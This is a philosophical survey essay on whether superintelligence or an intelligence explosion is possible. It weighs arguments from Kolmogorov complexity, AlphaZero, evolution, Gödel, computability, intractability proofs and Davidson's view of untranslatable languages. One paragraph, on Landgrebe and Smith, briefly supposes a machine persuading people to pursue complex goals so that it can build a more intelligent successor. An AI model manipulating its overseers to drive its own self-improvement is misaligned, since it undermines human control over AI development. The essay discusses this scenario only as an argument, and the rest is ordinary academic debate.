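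The words "on its own" matter to Chollet because he accepts that civilisation as a whole, with enough minds working together for long enough, may eventually create an AI more intelligent than any human. He denies that such AIs could then develop something greater than themselves, because no intelligent entity we know of "has ever designed anything smarter than itself" (quoted in the blog Morning Coffee). He therefore rejects an intelligence explosion but accepts that superintelligence is possible.

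In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says the argument also needs the premise that once civilisation has put a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further alone. Chess computers have already refuted this as a general rule. Having more people also helps less than one might think. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be any different from winning at chess.

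One possible answer is that AI researchers, unlike chess players, need chips and experiments. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster. That is still a large speedup, but he doesn't derive the figure from anything.

A more basic problem with Chollet's comparison is that an AI need not be like a single brain. Morning Coffee points out that one language model can run as thousands or millions of agents. If a company had one AI as capable as a good researcher and enough computers, it could have a million such researchers the same day. They might all make the same mistakes, but they would be far more like a research community than one person working alone.

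The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has been able to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or make an animal more intelligent. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel quotes this argument in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He believes that superintelligence is impossible, but he doesn't accept Chiang's argument.

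He is right not to. A tutor can talk to a pupil but can't add neurons or change how they connect. Programmers have complete access to their software, and can make it larger, alter how it learns, test the result and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Chiang's example isn't clearly true of people either. At the rate of the Flynn effect, average IQ scores rise by 30 points in a century, the gap between 70 and 100. Psychologists disagree about how much of that is a real gain in intelligence, and it happened across generations, not within one person. But people caused the rise in scores, mostly without intending to, through schooling, better diets and other changes.

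Aleksander objected that the builder needs complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replies that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, and that machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a route quite different from ours, in which case knowing ourselves would be of little use. Practical success also often comes before theory. For example, farmers bred faster horses for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

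### The limit from Kolmogorov complexity

The argument also has a mathematical version. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program with no input prints an object, that object's complexity can't be much greater than the program's length, because the program is one way to produce it. So if a program P₁ prints a successor P₂, which prints P₃, and so on, none of them can be much more complex than P₁.

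They can be slightly more complex. To produce the nth program, we need P₁, the number n, and an instruction to run each program in turn and stop at the nth. It takes about log₂ n bits to write n down, and a few more to mark where it ends:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. After a billion generations, the two logarithmic terms come to about 40 bits, or five letters of ordinary text. In 2010 the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney used a formal model to argue that programs can improve themselves without outside help but gain information only at this logarithmic rate. Yampolskiy discussed the limit in 2015 as one of several obstacles to self-improving software.

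The mathematics is correct, but complexity doesn't measure intelligence. If it did, the mathematics would rule out an explosion, or at least a closed one. A file of random coin flips is more complex than any chess program of the same length, yet it can't play chess. A program that plays perfectly by following every line of play to the end needs only a page or two of code, while strong but imperfect programs are much longer. A program can therefore play better than another and be less complex.

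Kolmogorov complexity also takes no account of running time. A short program can list every possible proof from the axioms of arithmetic, starting with the shortest. It will eventually print a proof of every theorem that follows from them, including many that nobody has proved yet. By Mahoney's measure the program adds almost nothing to its axioms, but mathematicians would learn a great deal if they had those proofs next week. The program would take far too long to provide them, and a better search method would reduce that time. One machine can be much more capable than another just because it finds in an hour what the other would find in a billion years.

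Even if complexity were the right measure, the limit applies only to a system that takes in nothing from outside. If a machine takes a photograph that can't be compressed below one megabyte, it gains about 8 million bits. A closed system would need roughly 2^8,000,000 generations to gain as much. Today's language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote, and a machine with a laboratory could learn things that nobody has written down. Turing noticed that a teacher who communicates only by rewards and punishments can pass on at most one bit of information with each, so he wanted the child machine to learn a language as well.

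The limit does show that a sealed machine could not discover facts about the world that its program and data don't already imply, such as the height of a particular mountain or which of two drugs has fewer side effects. A self-improving machine would have to learn such facts by observation, which takes time.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest case of people building something better than themselves by a general method. DeepMind announced it in 2017 and described it in full in *Science* the following year. It extended AlphaGo Zero's approach from Go to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no opening moves, human games or advice about how much a queen is worth, so it began by playing at random.

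AlphaZero has a neural network and a search procedure. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, p, and the whole position a value, v, which is its forecast of the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The search then explores possible continuations, 800 times per move during training, and spends more of its effort on moves that turn out well. The program chooses its move according to the share of the search that each move received, π. After the game, when the real result z is known, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

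(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The left-hand part is smallest when the forecast matches the result, and the right-hand part when the network's probabilities match the search's.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives a quiet move a probability of 0.9 and a queen sacrifice 0.1. The search follows the sacrifice, finds that it wins, and spends 600 of its 800 explorations there, so the quiet move's share is 0.25 and the sacrifice's is 0.75. The right-hand part of the formula is 1.75 with the old probabilities, and it falls to 0.56 if the network learns to match these shares. In a similar position later, the network gives the sacrifice a high probability straight away, so the search can start from there and look deeper. The network plus search plays slightly better than the network alone, so the network can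 keep improving by learning from it.

The table gives the results against the best programs DeepMind used for comparison.

| Game | Training time | First surpassed | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | Won 91% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, after 30 hours | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

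Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player. It had won none of the 100 games in an earlier match against AlphaZero, but critics complained that DeepMind had given it too little memory and an unnatural time limit. The 1,000-game match corrected both problems. The training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised processors generated the training games. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person 12,000 years at ten games a day.

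Nobody on the AlphaZero team could play chess at anything like its level, so for chess at least, the maker did not have to be as good as the product. AlphaZero is also a good test of the limit from Kolmogorov complexity, since it is very nearly a closed system. If we took its random numbers from a short formula and ran every step in a fixed order, its whole training would be a single short program that outputs the trained network. The network's complexity would then be hardly greater than that of the code that started out playing at random, so all the improvement came from computing time.

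However, chess is as easy to simulate and score as Go, and self-play always provides an opponent of the right strength. Most real work lacks these advantages. AlphaZero also didn't improve its own learning algorithm, which people had designed, and its skill at chess would not have helped it design a better one. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nothing can surpass its maker, but not an example of recursive self-improvement. Someone who accepts the counterexample can still believe that people can't build general intelligence, but they need a reason that applies to general intelligence and not to chess.

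### Evolution as a builder

Evolution produced general intelligence without having any itself, through only variation, inheritance and selection. A defender of the principle could reply that it applies to minds and not to blind processes, but people can run blind processes too. Turing compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because somebody who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. It would be strange if being able to think about the design made the experimenter less able to improve it.

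Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years to work with. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the process might be too complex to reproduce in any reasonable time. Chalmers replied that engineers need only run some process that resembles evolution in the relevant way, not repeat the history of life. He would be surprised if this took more than centuries, but he admitted he had no conclusive argument.

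Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler worry, which Chalmers discusses in the same reply. We can't infer that intelligence evolves easily from the fact that it evolved here, because if it hadn't, we wouldn't be here to ask. Suppose the universe has 10^22 suitable planets. If intelligent life appears on one in a thousand of them, there are 10^19 civilisations, and if it appears on one in 10^20, there are a hundred. In both cases, every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

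The controversial self-indication assumption would favour the first universe by a factor of 10^17, since it has that many times more civilisations. Chalmers agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that octopuses provide better evidence. We would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so we weren't bound to observe their cleverness. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and the last common ancestor was probably worm-like. Evolution has therefore produced fairly sophisticated minds at least twice from a simple start. This suggests that getting from a worm to an octopus's level of intelligence isn't extremely hard. It doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the worm, or to get from an octopus's level to ours, which has happened only once as far as anyone knows.

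Observer selection may limit what we can predict from evolution, but evolution is still a counterexample, because one success shows that a builder without intelligence can produce a mind, even if it took extraordinary luck. If the odds were one in 10^20, engineers who tried to copy evolution would almost certainly fail and would have to rely on emulation or machine learning instead.

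## Do mathematical theorems rule out superintelligence?

Some things are impossible for mathematical reasons, such as a program that can always tell whether other programs halt. If superintelligence were one of them, no amount of engineering could produce it. Several authors claim to have shown this, or at least that machines can never match people. But theorems are about precisely defined objects such as Turing machines, so every argument of this kind needs another premise that connects the mathematics to intelligence. The mathematics is mostly sound, but the connecting premises are not convincing.

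### Machines that no computer could design

Bringsjord's objection to Chalmers relies on a distinction between classes of computing machine. Level M2 consists of Turing machines, which include every ordinary computer. Level M3 consists of machines that can solve problems no Turing machine can. A hypothetical example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which can complete infinitely many steps and then carry on. It could solve the halting problem by running a program for infinitely many steps, making a mark if the program stopped, and then checking for the mark.

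As Chalmers presents it, Bringsjord's main argument amounts to this:

1. Human-level AI would be at M2.
2. A machine at M2 can never create a machine at M3.
3. Superintelligence would have to be at M3.
4. So human-level AI can never lead to superintelligence.

The theorem is that M2 can't create M3. Suppose a Turing machine printed a program that solved the halting problem. We could then build one Turing machine that printed this program and ran it on any question we liked. That machine would solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do.

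Bringsjord's argument assumes that superintelligence would have to be at M3. Chalmers's most important reply is that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If human minds are at M2, then so are mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of this range, so there may be plenty of room in it for AI+ and AI++. Similarly, a chess program that always plays the first legal move it finds and one that beats the world champion are both at M2.

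Bringsjord chose such a demanding standard because he and two colleagues believed that people who expect a singularity never explain how a superhuman machine would differ from a human-level one. In their view, a machine with only more data and speed would do nothing fundamentally new. Computational class provides a precise difference, but it is the wrong one for this debate. Human scientists have never solved the halting problem, and a machine could far outperform them at their work without solving it either.

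Chalmers also doubts that the theorem applies to machines that can act on the physical world, because it covers only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. Suppose nature contains a process that no Turing machine can imitate. An AI might discover it by experiment and send a factory instructions for a device that uses it. The instructions would be a finite text, and for any finite text there is a Turing machine that prints it. The AI would find it hard to test the device, but that wouldn't make the device impossible to build. If the device reported that a program halts, the AI could confirm this by running the program until it stopped, but no general method could confirm every report that a program runs for ever.

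There is no good evidence that nature contains such a process. Quantum computers can solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but none that a Turing machine could never solve, so they would not help if superintelligence had to be at M3. Grabowska and Gunia (2024) discuss quantum computers together with hypercomputation (computing beyond the limits of a Turing machine) and propose that superintelligence will not come from quantum technologies alone.

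Bringsjord's secondary argument is that humans are at M3 while AI can only be at M2, so AI will never reach even the human level. Chalmers replies that there is little reason to think humans are at M3. Even if they are, his answer to Penrose still applies, since engineers could use the same physical process as the brain. In the work with his two colleagues, Bringsjord concludes only that nobody can be certain human-level AI will ever exist, because it is mathematically consistent to suppose that people are above Turing machines and AI isn't. This is true, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require certainty.

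### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel

Lucas and Penrose do give a reason to think that people can do mathematics that no computing machine can. Suppose somebody claims that your mathematical ability exactly matches that of a machine that proves the theorems of a system S. By Gödel's theorem, the machine can't prove the Gödel sentence of S, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in S". You can see that this sentence is true, so you can do something that the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that you are not a machine.

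The weak point is the premise that you can see the sentence is true. Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* S contains no contradiction, the sentence is true, and the machine can prove that conditional statement too. To get further than the machine, you would have to know that S is consistent. If S described everything you could ever prove, it might be millions of lines long, and you would have no reliable way to check it. Experts have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a few axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. People also make mistakes, so a system that described a real mathematician might well be inconsistent, and then Gödel's theorem would not apply to it.

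The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it. This does not make everyone else more intelligent than Lucas. Similarly, a machine might be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence and still be better than any human at the rest of mathematics. Chalmers thinks that arguments like Lucas's fail, and even a sound one would show only that people have one ability that machines lack.

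### An upper bound on human intelligence

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann agrees that a standard Turing machine is a poor model of a mind, but for a different reason. Such a machine receives all its input at the start and keeps the same rules throughout, whereas minds interact with their surroundings, develop over generations and have no fixed stopping time. In 2012 he proposed a model with these features and used it to argue that growth in computing power will not produce superintelligence.

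In this model, any finite mind is equivalent to a device with a finite number of internal states that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. An evolving line of minds is an endless sequence of these devices, each of which keeps some of the states of the one before. The sequence doesn't have to be generated by a program. Suppose the tenth device contains a table of which programs up to ten bits long will halt, the eleventh has a table for programs up to eleven bits long, and so on. Each table is finite, so each device still has a finite number of states, but the whole sequence can answer every halting question, which no single program can do. The model doesn't explain where the tables would come from.

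Wiedermann measures the power of these sequences with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts yes-or-no questions by how often they alternate between "is there" and "for every".

| Class | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | A check that always finishes | Does this program stop within 1,000 steps? |
| Σ1 | Is there a t? | Is there a step t at which this program stops? |
| Σ2 | Is there a t such that for every s? | Is there a step t such that at every later step s, this program prints nothing? |
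| Σ3 | Is there a b such that for every n there is a t? | Is there a number b such that for every input n above b, there is a step t at which this program stops? |

The halting problem is an example of a Σ1 problem. If a program stops, you can find this out by running it. Whether a program ever finishes printing is an example of a Σ2 problem, and running the program might never settle it. If the program has printed nothing for a million steps, it may have finished printing, or it may print again at the next step.

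Even a magic box that solved the halting problem could not always settle whether a program will print forever. For any step t, you could use the box to check whether the program prints anything after t. If the printing ends, you will eventually reach a step for which the answer is no. If it never ends, every answer will be yes, but you may never learn that a no isn't still to come.

Wiedermann argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound at Σ2, and he calls any higher level superintelligence. His hierarchy has no top, so he accepts that superintelligence makes sense mathematically. But Σ2 contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function. He concludes that even exponential growth in computing power will not solve these problems or reach superintelligence.

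He is right that exponential growth is not enough to solve them. The busy beaver function gives the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine that has n internal states, uses two symbols, starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. For two, three, four and five states, the values are 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For six states, the value is greater than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. No program can compute this function, or even a function that always stays above it. If a program could, we would know how long to run any machine before concluding that it would never stop. Doubling our computing power every year would make almost no difference to a problem that grows this fast.

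But people can't solve these problems either. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if they find one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to settle whether such a number exists, and nobody knows whether the program would ever halt. Saying that human intelligence has an upper bound at Σ2 is like saying that human height has an upper bound of a mile. It is true, but it doesn't tell us how tall people are or rule out somebody twice as tall.

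Two minds that actually exist can't differ in this way. Wiedermann himself treats any finite mind as equivalent to a finite device, and he cites Lloyd's estimate that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre can store at most about 10^31 bits. A human brain and a computer that used all those bits would both be finite devices, less powerful than a Turing machine with its endless tape, but the computer could still be enormously more intelligent than the brain.

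Wiedermann also warns that a bacterium doesn't have the power of a Turing machine just because a Turing machine can model it. By the same reasoning, a person doesn't have the power of an infinite sequence of devices just because such a sequence can model one. He could answer that the sequence represents humanity over its whole future, not any one person. But machines could have successors too, and nothing in the model prevents those successors from being far ahead of humanity at every date.

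### Does an AI have to predict a brain?

The argument in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022, doesn't depend on uncomputable problems. Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, claim that engineers will not ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone those of a person. Their argument, slightly simplified, is:

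1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires technology at least comparable in intelligence to people.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
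6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but argue that we can't use those laws to predict what such a system will do. One reason is that averages leave out too much. A thousand rolls of one die have about the same average as one roll each of a thousand dice, but a thousand strangers' conversations won't tell you what your sister is about to say. A second reason is that her next remark may depend on something that happened ten years ago, not just on the last few sentences. A third is that small errors in a model can grow exponentially. An error that starts at one part in a million and doubles every second will be as large as the quantity itself after 20 seconds.

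They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. They say that making complex systems predictable would take mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever be possible. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022).

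Smith's colleague Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that "we cannot model complex systems" can mean either that nobody knows of a method (the Epistemic Cannot) or that there can't be one (the Logical Cannot). Landgrebe and Smith claim that there can't be one, but their evidence shows only that nobody knows of one. They cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but that proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and they offer no such proof. Rapaport is unconvinced by the appeal to great physicists, because hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and their descendants invented it. He also quotes a book on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority. The book describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

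Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics. That would still be an important result, because nobody needs to fear a machine that engineers have no practical way to build, even if it is logically possible. The more damaging objection is that engineers don't need a predictive model of the brain to build AGI.

Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. Two programs that sort the same list of names by different methods simulate each other, because they produce the same result, but neither emulates the other, because their steps differ. AGI requires only simulation, and it needn't reproduce any particular person. People vary in intelligence, and the machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

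Prediction is the wrong test, as weather models illustrate. No forecaster can tell you whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now, but a computer model can simulate a realistic rainy afternoon. Similarly, a machine can say something sensible without being able to predict what you would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith also hold machines to a higher standard of reliability than people. They think a machine will fail because it may miss a pun, or respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that people sometimes do both. He says we deal with a complex world by using incomplete models of it, and quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that thinking works only because it ignores most of what is going on. Rapaport adds that a machine that missed puns might still "rule the world".

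The language models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the claim that emulation is the only way. Their developers trained them mostly on text, without a model of the brain, and they can hold long conversations, write working programs and answer hard questions in most academic subjects. In a passage that Rapaport quotes from the first edition, Landgrebe and Smith said it was impossible even to begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Today's models respond appropriately to most conversations. The claim could still be true if "any" means "every", but people don't respond appropriately to every conversation either.

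The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) extends the argument to large language models and discusses practical intelligence, or knowing how to do things rather than knowing facts, but Landgrebe and Smith's core argument is unchanged. They can fairly say that a system that writes good essays doesn't have a crow's ability to find food, build a nest and avoid hawks. Rapaport thought in 2024 that language models only appeared to reason, plan and understand. But he added that nobody had shown these abilities to be uncomputable, and he suggested combining language models with older methods that handle some of them better. Current systems show that a machine can have a wide range of abilities without emulating a brain, though they don't prove that AGI is possible.

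Landgrebe and Smith have a further argument against a capability explosion. In the early stages, a machine that wanted to build a more intelligent successor would need people's help, so it would have to persuade them to pursue a series of very complex goals. Landgrebe and Smith argue that only an AGI could do this, and that AGI is impossible. But people may not need persuading, because AI companies already want better systems and ask their current ones to help write the code.

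### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

A problem can be computable but take too long to solve in practice, like a planning problem in which each extra item doubles the work. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method for solving it becomes impractically slow in this way as the problem grows.

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions and tries to build such a system from examples. Each example consists of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

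Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, which we pick at random from a distribution D.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of somebody who picks a behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat random guessing. It may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

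This is a very low standard. If 5 of 100 possible replies to a greeting are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time could count as a solution. Dr Ingenia's method is even allowed to fail on most attempts. If meeting this standard is intractable, building a machine that really behaves like a person should be at least as hard.

The proof shows that if Dr Ingenia had a fast method, we could use it to solve another problem that is known to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, you can draw as many strings of 0s and 1s as you like, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. You know that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to work out which. With Dr Ingenia's method, you could proceed as follows:

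1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give her the examples.
2. Test the program she finds on 1,000 new examples.
3. If it gets about 600 right, this is almost certainly not luck, so a perfect program must exist.
4. If it gets only about 500 right, try again in case her method failed. If no attempt ever does better, there is probably no perfect program.

A smaller margin would require more test examples, but the method would still be fast. Most computer scientists assume that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution. If they're right, Perfect-vs-Chance has none either, so Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

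Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the meaning of D changes. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of situations and human responses to them. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can generate. A method might learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not involve people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can follow, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

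Ciphers show why some patterns are hard to learn. Suppose we label each string by encrypting it with a good cipher and a secret key. A short program that contains the key can predict every label, but to anyone without the key the labels look random. Human behaviour has patterns that are much easier to learn. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language, and people who hear "good morning" tend to say it back.

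Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out things computers can already do. We could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, though neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. It would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable.

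The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a helpful inductive bias, or built-in tendency to look for some patterns before others. They treated a shape as the same shape wherever it appeared in the picture. Neerlandistiek (2024), summarizing a talk by van Rooij, says that learning human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every real learner makes such assumptions. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped and learns to behave like a person within a few years. An intractability proof would have to show that engineers can't find any bias that works as well.

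Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can use ciphers too, so human behaviour includes some patterns that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy answers that people can't hold many steps in their heads, so they usually need pencil and paper to carry out a complicated procedure. If the examples include their written working, the pattern may be much easier to learn. If the examples leave it out, the problem may be impossible but uninteresting. A machine that can't predict a coded message without the key is no less human-like, because people can't predict it either.

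Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because her conditions are ideal. Guerzhoy replies that her task may still be harder in one way, because it requires her to learn from arbitrary distributions. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has described its distribution precisely enough to prove that it is or isn't.

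Language models are strong evidence against the connecting premise, that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest patterns a program could produce. A program that guessed the next word of a text at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would be right about once in 50,000 tries. Today's models do far better, on texts about almost any subject. Their success can't refute the theorem itself, because the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as problems become larger without limit, and no finite number of successes can disprove that.

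Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems that people can build in the short run "decoys". In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat this and say that careful tests can expose them. The theorem doesn't support calling current models decoys, because a decoy that gave human-like responses slightly more often than chance would solve Dr Ingenia's problem. Current models may still work very differently from human minds, and they certainly make some mistakes that people wouldn't.

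Superintelligence also doesn't have to be human-like. AlphaZero became far better than people at chess without studying human games, and it would probably be bad at predicting an average player's moves. Even if learning to imitate people were intractable, a machine might still learn to do their work better than they do.

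## Could we recognise a superior mind as a mind?

A machine that does our work better than we do might think in ways so foreign to us that we couldn't tell it was thinking. Some philosophers have argued that the idea of a mind we could never understand makes no sense. A weaker mind might not understand a superior mind's thoughts, might have no evidence that there are any thoughts, or might have no evidence of superior results. There is a good case that we might not understand the thoughts, but a much weaker one that we would have no evidence of them. The idea of superintelligence can still hold even without that evidence.

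### Davidson's untranslatable language

The best-known argument of this kind is in Davidson's 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, which was not about machines. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* attacked the popular view that different cultures or periods organise their experience with different systems of categories, or conceptual schemes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Davidson associated a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another. Two groups would then have different schemes only if neither could translate the other's language.

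Suppose two machines exchange long streams of pulses, and somebody suggests that the pulses are a language that people could never translate. To show that they are a language, we would have to match some of them with beliefs, requests or things around the machines, and we would then have started to translate them. If every attempt failed, the pulses could just as well be noise from a faulty power supply. So any evidence that we can't interpret the pulses is also evidence that they aren't a language.

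Davidson supported this with an argument about truth. He took the claim that a set of beliefs "fits reality" to mean that the beliefs are true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he thought we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, whose theory of truth requires a statement of this form for every sentence of a language: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words translate the German sentence. If nobody could translate a sentence, we would have nothing to write after "if and only if".

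He also rejected the idea of partly different schemes. Two points of view differ only if we can compare them within a common framework, and then they have a great deal in common. If we can translate much of what a superintelligent machine says, it isn't completely foreign to us, and if we can translate nothing, we have no grounds to say that it speaks. Davidson also held that thought requires language, so we couldn't say instead that the machine thinks without language.

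But evidence of language doesn't have to come from translation. Nobody has deciphered Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but archaeologists are confident that it is writing because the same groups of signs recur on clay tablets, often next to numerals. Davidson could answer that Linear A is only untranslated, not untranslatable, and that we already know people wrote it. This is fair, but we would also know something about a machine's origins.

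A complete failure of translation also seems unlikely in practice. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they answer in English. A later system might use English with us and something we couldn't understand with its copies, but its English would still give us the same grounds for saying that it speaks.

### People with a mental age of nine

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel was arguing against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. The thesis allows for things we can't conceive yet, since people who have never seen snow may have no idea of it but could acquire one. It doesn't count a thing as conceivable if somebody could conceive it only after a dramatic improvement in their mental faculties, because that person would no longer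 be one of "us".

Nagel found the thesis "crazily self-important" at first sight, given how small a part of the universe we are, but he thought some philosophers had an argument for it. In a shortened version of Edward's reconstruction, it runs:

1. To suppose that something is beyond our conception, we have to apply at least one of our own general concepts to it, such as existence or truth.
2. This makes sense only if a thing can fall under one of our concepts and still have properties that no concept within our reach can describe.
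3. Nothing can.
4. So the idea of something beyond our conception makes no sense, and whatever exists is conceivable by us.

Nagel rejects step 3. People with a permanent mental age of nine could not understand many things that we understand, but those things would still be real. There might also be beings as far above us as we are above those people, who could conceive of things that we can't.

Edward objects that this only explains why it is natural to reject step 3. Nagel never discusses Tarski, so he hasn't answered the reason Davidson gave. But the example shows more than Edward allows. Imagine a philosopher among the people with a mental age of nine who repeats Davidson's argument word for word and concludes that every truth is translatable into their language. We know that general relativity is a very good theory. If their language can't express it, the philosopher's conclusion is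 false. If it can, then a language can contain truths that none of its speakers could ever understand.

Edward's own example shows how a language could do that. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate this on the board, but the child doesn't understand. Tests show that the child never will, except in easy positions. Yet the explanation uses only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move". The child isn't missing a concept, but still can't follow how the moves lead to checkmate.

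In the same way, superior beings might make statements that translate perfectly into English but no English speaker could ever follow. Step 2 is therefore false, and Davidson can consistently accept that some things are beyond our conception. On this reading, his argument doesn't count against superintelligence, because it allows for a mind whose reasoning nobody could follow, as long as its sentences could be put into English.

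### Ideas that are closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human beings have already run into such a limit, which he calls cognitive closure. A mind is closed to a property of the world if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. An article in The Transmitter compares this with Nagel's example of a bat. Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like to find your way by sonar, and McGinn went further, arguing that human brains can never understand human consciousness, even in principle. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we cannot conceive of that property.

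One sign of closure, on this view, is that philosophers keep returning to the same unsatisfactory theories of consciousness. The AI researcher Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, accepts that this may reveal a limitation in human minds, but he thinks the limitation is our ingrained habit of asking what consciousness really *is*, as if there were a hidden fact to discover. The problem may also just be very hard. Deutsch, who denies that anything is closed to us, would expect somebody to solve it eventually.

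Even if McGinn is right, people don't need a theory of consciousness to know that they are conscious. Nagel took it for granted that bats have experiences. In both cases we can know that a mind exists without being able to understand an important fact about it. Chalmers suggests that if the problem of consciousness turns out to be too hard for us, our superintelligent descendants might make progress on it.

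Wolpert (2022), one of the two mathematicians behind the no-free-lunch theorem, asks whether there are things we can't even conceive of, and what we could ever find out about them. This ignorance would be deeper than not knowing an answer. We will never know how many fish were alive a million years ago, but we can ask, whereas a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, can't conceive of any question. Wolpert suspects that language may not free us from limits on what we can conceive of, and that mathematics may share them because people ultimately formulate it in human language.

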